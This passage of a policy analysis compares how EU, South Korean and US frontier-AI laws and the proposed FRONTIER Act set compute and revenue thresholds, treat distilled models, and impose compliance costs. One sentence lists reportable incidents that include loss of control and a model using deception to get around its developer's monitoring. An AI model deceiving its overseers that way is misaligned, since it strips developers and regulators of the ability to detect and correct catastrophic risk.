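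If a firm does not know how much compute its base model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. DeepSeek's student model would be under both.

When a modification exceeds a third, the firm's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only its changes. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must also meet the systemic-risk duties.

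The Commission's stricter April 2025 draft also applied a one-third test when a company modified its own model. In the final text, the rule covers only firms that modify another provider's model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). A company's own later versions remain part of the original model's lifecycle.

These rules can treat identical models differently. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then adds 1.5 × 10^24 more, including those used to generate private training text with a teacher model. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission. If another firm does the additional training instead, it uses a sixth of the original compute, which is below the indicative one-third threshold, so it normally does not become a provider. The original provider's model stays at 9 × 10^24, and neither firm automatically owes systemic-risk duties for the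 finished model. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A distilled model that gained dangerous abilities from a small amount of training could meet that test, but its developer could not tell from the compute figures.

The guidelines also do not specify whether training a student on a teacher's answers could count as modifying the teacher. The one-third rule mostly makes sense for a firm that changes an existing model's parameters. A firm that trains a separate student does not change the teacher, so the better comparison is with the student's base model, if it has one.

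### How firm is the Commission's guidance?

The guidelines are the only known official text that directly addresses a teacher model's compute. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce these duties and has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so most companies have good reason to follow them.

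The July 2025 version of the guidelines still appears to be current. The European Commission's official page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, July 18 and April 28, but describes the same 10^23 threshold. The July date is probably a mistake for July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's summary of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to the compute thresholds.

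The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

No known Commission decision or court ruling applies the compute count to a distilled model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to continue them after August 2026, with formal powers for cases where discussion fails. This may be one reason no ruling is known, since a company could settle how to count its distilled model's compute in these discussions without other developers learning the answer.

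### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The country's science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 or more cumulative operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of such systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the government.

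Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft that required a system both to reach 10^26 operations and to meet further criteria. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that also had a compute threshold alongside risk-based criteria. A distilled model above 10^26 operations might therefore have no safety duties if it did not meet the other criteria.

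The word "cumulative" suggests that the teacher's pretraining would count for the pruned student, because the student keeps parameters that came from that pretraining. It is much less clear whether the teacher's pretraining would count for the from-scratch student. The threshold also applies to an AI system, which can contain several models, so regulators may have to decide whether to add up the models' training compute.

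The detailed rules were still unfinished on August 24, 2026, when BSA (2026), a software industry group, submitted an opinion on the ministry's draft notice about how to carry out the safety duty. It asked the ministry to wait until the Act's revision was complete. No known Korean guidance addresses a teacher model's compute.

| Law | Compute threshold | What the law or guidance counts | Start date |
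|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original run and later modifications, with no mention of teachers | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same as California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The same as California | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, as an indication | Computation that directly contributes to updating parameters | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
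| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Cumulative compute, including private synthetic data and reused parameters but not a teacher's training | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further criteria | Cumulative training compute, with no known rule on teachers | January 22, 2026 |

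## Which low-revenue firms with large training budgets owe the duties?

In California, New York and Illinois, a low-revenue lab owes frontier-model duties only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Even then it owes only the lighter duties, because the heavier ones apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add a spending test but keep a revenue condition, so a lab with no sales would still owe only the lightest duties, however much it spent.

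### The two tiers in state law

The $500 million threshold applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

| State | Every frontier developer | Only developers above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, honest statements, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, reports on internal use |
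| New York | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, honest statements | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the program's costs |
| Illinois | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, honest statements, whistleblower protection | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

The lighter duties require even less of a lab that sells nothing and keeps its models inside the company, because it never has to publish a transparency report. Reports on internal use would be much more relevant to such a lab, but only developers above the revenue threshold have to write them. California's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large frontier developers, so a lab below the threshold that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not risk that fine.

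The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so it also applies with a delay. If a lab launches its first product in January 2027 and earns $3 billion by December, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because it sold nothing in 2026.

### Labs with money but no sales

Safe Superintelligence is the obvious example of a company that a revenue test exempts. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors put in about $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion the following spring. If the company spent all of this on computing at the $3.92 on-demand price used earlier, it could pay for about nine training runs of 10^26 operations.

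Thinking Machines Lab, whose distillation research is discussed above, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and began selling Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models, that October. Reflection AI, which plans to release open-weight models, raised $2 billion, also in October. These amounts show roughly what the companies could afford, not what they have spent. Both are private and do not have to publish accounts, and they have mostly not disclosed their training compute. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either is a frontier developer.

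The objection to a revenue test is that several of the risks these laws address have little to do with sales. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and a lab can lose control of a model it uses only for its own research. A company that plans to build an extremely capable system before selling anything could go years without revenue, and officials would know less about it during that time than about a competitor with a popular chatbot.

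Supporters of a revenue test reply that it protects startups and is easy to audit. Revenue is a single figure that companies already calculate for tax authorities and investors. Calculating AI spending takes more judgment, because someone has to decide which salaries, chips and buildings to include. A lab without customers also gives outsiders fewer opportunities to misuse its models.

The point about auditing is a good one, but the point about startups is weaker, because the compute threshold already exempts startups that cannot afford a run of 10^26 operations, which costs at least about $170 million. The revenue test adds protection only for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model of that size. Few of these companies have small budgets, though some may have a small staff.

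### The June 2026 draft

The first federal proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have exempted low-revenue labs completely. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the discussion draft, dated June 2, 2026. It also covered subjects such as workforce training and cybersecurity, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described its frontier-model rules as the most important part for many AI companies.

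The draft had two tiers, both with revenue tests. A company counted as a frontier developer only if it had trained or started to train a model above 10^26 operations and had earned more than $50 million in the preceding calendar year. It became a large frontier developer above $500 million, the same threshold the states use. Neither tier had a spending test, so a lab with no revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer, not even to report the theft of its model.

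Such a lab could also have lost its state duties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could cover the three state laws on frontier developers. If so, a lab that now has to report serious incidents in California would not have had to report them to anyone.

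### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill. Baeza Garcia describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader draft (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The sponsors argue that oversight should depend on a developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

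The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the revenue condition from the lowest tier and adds a spending criterion to the two higher ones. Firms in each tier also owe the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model it deploys, incident reports within 72 hours, and no knowingly false statements in transparency reports |
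| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, regular reports on internal use, and registration with a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization, which reports at least every six months |

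The compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The licensed organization has a harder job, because it must also judge whether the framework is good enough.

All the dollar amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. The large tier's revenue condition is much lower than the states', since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. Companies must check their position on the first day of every month, so there is less delay than under a calendar-year test.

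Suppose a lab that has already spent $2 billion starts selling a product in January and earns $5 million a month. By the end of October it has earned exactly $50 million, which is not enough to make it a large frontier developer. By the end of November it has earned $55 million, and it becomes one on December 1. If the Act has been in force for long enough, the lab then has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. At the same rate of sales, it would earn $60 million a year and stay in California's lighter tier indefinitely.

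A lab that never sells anything stays in the lowest tier whether it spends $2 billion or $20 billion, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending. The revenue condition is hard to defend as protection for startups, since it matters only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years. The spending condition already keeps everyone else out of the large tier.

The lowest tier also requires little of a lab that does not release its models. As in the states, a lab must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and the ban on false statements applies only to those reports. Even a lab that does release a model may have little to report about catastrophic risk, because the report must describe the assessments carried out under the developer's safety framework, and the lowest tier does not require a framework.

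Incident reporting still applies to unreleased models, and the bill enforces it more strictly than California does. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Reportable incidents include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

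### What counts as spending or revenue

The FRONTIER Act's measure of spending is much broader than the compute cost in New York's 2025 bill, which covered only the final training run. It includes money that a company pays or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The $40 million that a firm paid for a teacher model's answers in the earlier example would almost certainly count. The cost of failed experiments and researchers' salaries would probably count too.

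The bill's definition applies regardless of accounting method. If a company buys $600 million of training chips, the full price probably counts when the company pays or owes it, even though its accounts would normally spread the cost over several years. The bill has no rule for dividing the cost of chips used both to train models and to serve customers, so a company close to the $1 billion threshold could have good reason to attribute more of that cost to serving customers.

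Counting spending on security and evaluation toward the threshold is questionable. Casper and colleagues recommended excluding work that only reduces risks to society, so that a threshold would not discourage it. Under the bill, a lab with enough revenue and $980 million in other AI spending would enter the large tier by spending $20 million to protect its models from theft. The effect is probably small, since few companies will be that close to the threshold, but Congress could easily avoid it.

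Revenue is simpler to measure, but the bill does not define "gross revenues." That could matter a great deal for a lab funded mainly by investors. A lab that keeps $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent interest earns $40 million a year, or $120 million over 36 months. If interest counts as revenue, the lab meets the $50 million condition without selling anything. Company accounts usually list interest separately from sales, so the lab would have a reasonable argument that interest does not count. A short definition would settle whether the bill's spending test applies to such labs.

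The definition of an affiliate has a similar gap. It refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. Read literally, it covers a parent that owns a lab through a holding company but not one that owns the lab directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might well read the definition more broadly. On either reading, a large investor that does not control the lab is not an affiliate, so a lab can take billions from a technology company without having that company's revenue counted with its own.

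### Emergency orders and distilled models

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use, after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This part of the Act applies to low-revenue labs as fully as to any others. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

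These orders are also the only place where the bill deals with distillation. Unless an order provides otherwise, it extends to two groups of related models:

- **Modified models:** any model made by changing the named model's parameters, including by fine-tuning, pruning or merging.
- **Derived models:** any model developed after the developer receives the order and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, parameters or internal representations.

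Neither group has a minimum amount of compute or spending. An order against the teacher would cover the pruned student described earlier, regardless of when the company made it. The order could cover the from-scratch and borrowed-base students only if the company developed them after receiving it, and even then the company could dispute whether the teacher's answers were a substantial part of their training. The from-scratch student trained on 36 trillion tokens of other data and 24 billion tokens of the teacher's answers, counting repeats. The answers were less than 0.1 percent of the total, but they may account for much of the student's reasoning ability.

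An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not normally bind an unrelated company that had already bought the teacher model's answers and trained a student model on its own. The power could therefore stop a lab from continuing with a dangerous model under another name, but it could not take back what other companies had already distilled from that model.

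### Three firms under four texts

Three hypothetical firms illustrate the differences. The first two have each trained one model above 10^26 operations, spending more than $100 million on compute. Their total AI spending figures cover the past 36 months, and the second firm earned all its revenue in the last calendar year. The third firm has trained only small student models from scratch on answers from another company's model, spending $3 million on compute for each.

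| Firm | New York's 2025 text | California's SB 53 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $2 billion spent | Full duties | Lighter duties | No duties | Lowest-tier duties |
| $60 million in revenue, $1.2 billion spent | Full duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Large-tier duties |
| $10 billion in revenue, only small distilled models | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |

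Only New York's 2025 text would have given the first firm the full set of duties, because it set a threshold for compute spending and none for revenue. The FRONTIER Act does distinguish between the first two firms, but it strangely gives the heavier duties to the one that spent $800 million less, because that firm had sales.

The first firm's duties also depend entirely on the size of its largest training run. If it had divided the $2 billion among many models of 9 × 10^25 operations each, it would have no duties under any of the four texts. Total spending matters only for a developer that already has a frontier model.

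The third firm could have hundreds of millions of users and still owe none of the duties. New York's distillation clause would not have applied either, because each student model cost less than $5 million. Even a very low revenue threshold would not cover this firm, because the threshold applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers.

### Should the law regulate the firm by its research budget?

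Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued instead for regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and for identifying those companies by something like their total spending on AI research and development. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in 2025. Like Hooker, they reasoned that training compute has become a less reliable guide to a single model. They added that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, such as how well it guards its research and what it does with unreleased models.

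This approach works well for low-revenue labs. A lab that spends $2 billion on research is covered whether or not it has customers, and it can prepare for the duties before it trains a particular model. The approach also avoids much of the difficulty with distillation. If a company trains a large teacher for its own use and sells only the students, officials do not have to decide how much of the teacher's compute belongs to each student, because the company's budget already includes all of the models.

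The most serious objection to a spending test is that it misses developers who do a lot with little money, and distillation makes such developers more common. A company with a $50 million budget could download a strong open model, train it on a better model's answers and release the result publicly. Defenders can answer that new dangers will usually appear first at the companies with the largest budgets, since a distilled model rarely gets far ahead of the best existing models. Officials would then have some warning before smaller firms caught up, though the warning is useful only if it leads to precautions that still work once the dangerous ability is widely available.

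A large AI budget can also be harmless. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving software, or a bank might spend as much on fraud detection, without training a general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by also requiring a model above 10^26 operations. But a company with a large budget can then stay outside the law by keeping every model below that threshold, which is the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. A law could instead combine the spending test with a much lower compute threshold or a requirement that the company develop general-purpose models. Either would exclude most carmakers and banks while still covering a company that reached the frontier through many smaller runs.

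The accounting problem is manageable. American companies that claim the federal tax credit for research already have to identify their qualifying expenses. The tax credit excludes some costs that the FRONTIER Act would count, but the work is familiar to accountants. Disputes would matter mainly for companies near the threshold. A lab that has spent $2 billion is well above a $1 billion threshold under almost any accounting method.

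For low-revenue labs, spending is a better measure than revenue. It corresponds more closely to what a lab can build, and a $1 billion threshold exempts ordinary startups without a revenue condition. Some test of the models themselves is still needed, because a spending threshold cannot identify an unusually dangerous model that was cheap to train.

### Which state laws would the FRONTIER Act displace?

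The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bill covers laws that states have already passed, but it also bars states from enforcing such obligations, and the summary shows that the sponsors intend to cover existing laws.

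California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas. States could also keep laws that apply to businesses generally, protect minors, or regulate how people and companies use AI. The restriction has no end date, whereas the June draft set a three-year limit.

The change would be fairly small for a lab with no sales, which would exchange one set of light duties for another, with real penalties and a shorter reporting deadline than California's. It would be much greater for some established companies. Suppose a firm earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI over three years, including training one model with more than 10^26 operations. Under California law, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Under the federal bill, it would be in the lowest tier because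 it has spent less than $1 billion, and it would no longer need a framework.

As written, the bill could also end state framework requirements up to a year before the federal ones begin. It gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but its section on state laws has no delay.

None of this is law yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI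 bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by September 17.

No later action on the FRONTIER Act is known as of December 6, 2026, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced other members' outline for an alternative bill on November 19. Until Congress passes a law, state laws are the only U.S. rules for low-revenue labs to follow, and only California's is in force so far.

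## What do the duties cost a small firm, and how do firms respond to thresholds?

Most estimates of what frontier-model duties cost a developer fall between about $100,000 and a little over $1 million. That is a small expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It would be a large expense for a company with a $6 million training budget, but the American state laws do not cover such a company. Firms in other industries stay just below regulatory thresholds to avoid such costs, but nobody has established that AI developers do the same.

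### Official estimates

Legislative analysts mostly estimate what a bill will cost the government. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) expected SB 53 to cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for outside consultants and eight staff. The committee did not estimate developers' costs, and there is no known official estimate of those costs under New York's RAISE Act.

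The closest official estimate of the compliance burden comes from a federal rule that never took effect. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. Its Federal Register notice (2024) estimated a total of 5,000 hours of work a year for zero to 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five.

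*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Will Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but it comes from the head of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

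### Estimates from critics and supporters

Rinehart, who opposed the RAISE Act, also estimated its cost. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he had several language models read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage in one of California's cost studies, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate Rinehart quotes, it could cost as much as $1.1 million.

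These are guesses generated by chatbots, and they vary widely. They also seem to be based on an earlier version of the bill, since Rinehart describes yearly outside audits that the version passed in June 2025 did not require.

The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, was campaigning for stricter European rules, so it had reason to show that compliance was cheap. It tried to offset this by using San Francisco salaries and the most demanding draft then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra employees for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute.

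| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €820,000 | about €980,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

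The percentages in the last row are low partly because The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips and pay a full year of salaries, which brings the investment at 10^26 operations to almost €2 billion. At the rental prices used earlier, €1.4 million would still be about 1 percent or less of the cost of the run.

This estimate predates the EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. No similar estimate for the code is known. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could mostly meet even the code's most intensive requirements. According to interface, a think tank, the drafters expected the code's safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 providers at a time.

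Two much higher figures, €400,000 per system and 17 percent of a system's total cost, often appear in debates about the AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites both, but they are estimates for AI systems, which other parts of the Act regulate. Seventeen percent of a $100 million training run would be $17 million, many times what The Future Society estimated for a model of that size.

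None of these estimates includes the cost of delaying a release because a test went badly, which could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but no frontier developer is known to have published what it has spent on compliance.

### One fixed cost and three budgets

Suppose compliance costs $1 million per model, whatever the model cost to train. For the last two columns of the table, suppose also that the developer spends its whole budget on computing for one model, at the H100 prices given earlier.

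| Training budget | Compliance cost as a share | Enough for 10^26 operations? | Enough for 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 17% | No | No |
| $100 million | 1% | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

A cost of 17 percent would be a serious burden, but a firm with $6 million cannot train a model large enough to fall under the duties in California, New York or Illinois, or the EU's systemic-risk duties. It could fall under the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, which start at about 10^23 operations. The Future Society cites a European Commission estimate of €20,000 to €30,000 for the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system. If documentation for a general-purpose model costs about the same, it would take roughly half a percent of the firm's budget.

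The firm with $100 million would be exempt in the American states but could owe the full systemic-risk duties in Europe. Complying there would cost it 1 percent of its budget, a noticeable but affordable amount.

Staff may be scarcer than money, however. A lab with 20 people that assigns five to compliance gives up a quarter of its staff, even if it has $1 billion in the bank, and the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities are often the ones developing it. AI may reduce this burden. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. That would help more with documentation and reports than with decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

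### The case made by startup and open-source groups

Startup groups argue that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they fall hardest on small firms. Research on the EU's data-protection law supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found the law reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1 percent and raised production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, but small firms bore most of the burden. It concludes that lawmakers should reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as the American frontier laws do.

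Many of the startup groups' specific complaints concern firms that these laws do not cover:

- The Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53's safety protocols would be a heavy burden for startups. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reprinted its letter beside a summary of the amended bill, which required such protocols only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The letter also attacked a $100 million compute-cost test that is not in the final law.
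- Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argued in a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI bills burden small developers with no ties to the state. That may be true of other AI bills, but few small developers could reach the frontier laws' compute threshold.
- Tanenblatt (2026), in *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, describes PerceptIn, a startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, faced a bill of more than $344,000 per project, and later closed. PerceptIn made self-driving vehicles. Tanenblatt works for Dentons, a law firm that advises companies on regulation.
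- Eden warned that a $1 million fine could threaten the survival of a startup with $50 million in funding, but this relied on the misreading of New York's $5 million floor discussed earlier.

Other complaints do concern covered firms. Eden pointed out that developers would not know what counted as "reasonable" protection under the RAISE Act until regulators and courts had decided cases. He also objected to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because investigations often take weeks and the Act did not clearly protect a developer whose honest early report turned out to be wrong. The amended law keeps this deadline even for low-revenue labs, which may not have lawyers ready to respond.

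The AI Alliance argued that large developers would stop releasing open models to avoid liability for what other people did with them. Startups and researchers would then lose models they build on, even though the Act placed no duties on them. This was a reasonable concern about the bill as passed, but it is weaker now that New York has dropped the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. No company is known to have withheld an open model because of the state frontier laws.

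### The sponsors' reply

Supporters answer that a company able to pay for such a large training run can also pay for a safety plan. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies" and required little more than large developers already did voluntarily. Assembly Member Bores made a similar argument for the RAISE Act. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of the earlier SB 1047, called that bill's requirements "not onerous," partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

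The estimates support the sponsors on cost, since spending $1 million on compliance adds less than 1 percent to the cost of even the cheapest training run of 10^26 operations. The sponsors' reply is less convincing on staff time and legal uncertainty, which depend more on a company's headcount than on its computing budget.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, suggested that lawmakers could protect small companies with a threshold based on revenue or number of employees. It cited federal workplace-safety rules that excuse businesses with 10 or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. A headcount threshold would address the staffing problem directly, but it could also exempt a lab with billions of dollars and only a few dozen employees.

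### Penalties

New York greatly reduced the RAISE Act's maximum fines between its first and last versions. Rinehart describes an early version with fines of 5 percent of compute costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The version that passed in June 2025 used fixed amounts instead, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment cut these by 90 percent.

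| Text | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, early version | 5% of compute costs | 15% of compute costs |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Up to $10 million | Up to $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |

The early version's percentage-based fines equal the 2025 amounts when compute costs $200 million. Above that, the early version would have allowed larger fines, such as $50 million and then $150 million for a $1 billion training run.

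The current maximum penalty for a first violation is about the same as the estimated cost of complying. A company that considered only the money might risk not complying, especially if it thought the state was unlikely to notice. Repeated violations, bad publicity and the possibility of a court order make that less attractive. New York can also fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without filing its disclosure statement, in addition to the program fees it owes.

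### The exemption for academic research

New York's amended law keeps the exemption for universities doing academic research and extends it to the Empire AI Consortium and Institute, which provides computing for research in the state. California's SB 53 has no such exemption.

The AI Alliance criticized the exemption, arguing that a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's and that much important research happens in companies, which might leave New York or stop working with its universities. The exemption probably makes little difference for now, since few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

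The EU's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research is broader because companies can use it too. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) warn that a company could label commercial work as research and put it on the market later. They compare this to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from whaling limits.

### How firms respond to thresholds in other fields

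If a rule applies only to firms of a certain size or larger and complying is expensive, some firms will stay just below that size. Economists call this bunching, and they can use it to estimate what the rule costs, since firms give up growth or profit to stay exempt.

In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied France, where many labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Using data on all firms from 1995 to 2007, they found that an unusually large number stopped just short of 50. They then fitted a model of how large each firm would have grown without the laws, and found that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The loss to society was about 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly because French wages did not adjust fully. With flexible wages, it would have been 1.3 percent.

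*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) is closer to the AI laws because it concerns disclosure. It examines rules that apply to American public companies once the value of their publicly traded shares passes a threshold. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers compared the distribution of company sizes with the distribution before each rule existed and found significant bunching under three thresholds. Companies can stay below a threshold by, for example, borrowing instead of issuing shares. The researchers used the extent of this avoidance to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value.

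### Do AI developers do the same?

An AI lab planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold could easily shrink the run to avoid it. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a lab planning 1.05 × 10^26 could cut the run by 5 percent, lose very little capability and save several million dollars in computing as well as the cost of compliance. A lab planning a run five times the threshold would have to give up far more capability, and would probably just comply.

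Yew and colleagues call this "FLOP-gaming." Their examples include spreading training over many separate devices, which makes total compute hard to measure, and distillation. They present these as hypotheses and acknowledge that there is little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far. Kumar and Manning also mention that regulation could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, but they did not measure this.

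Epoch AI names Llama 3 70B and Yi-Lightning as models trained with slightly less compute than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. But Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, before the Act took effect, and released a model well above the threshold three months later. Meta therefore probably didn't choose the smaller model's size to avoid the Act.

Distilled models are even harder to interpret as evidence of avoidance, because companies would make them without any thresholds, simply because they are cheaper to run. A student model below 10^25 operations is therefore not evidence of avoidance without other evidence of the developer's motive, such as internal documents or a sudden change in model sizes after a law took effect.

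It is also unclear whether thresholds are the reason companies disclose less about their training compute. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a law covers a company, but companies also have competitive reasons for it. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold.

No one has established that AI training runs bunch just below the thresholds, and bunching would be difficult to detect with public data. The French study used records of every firm, while only a few dozen models are known to be near or above the thresholds. Many of the compute figures for these models are rough estimates that could be wrong by more than the model's distance from the threshold. Regulators have better information, but mostly about models above the threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission when a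 model crosses 10^25 operations, but a provider that stops at 9 × 10^24 does not have to report how close it came.

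## How could a threshold cover distilled models without a loophole?

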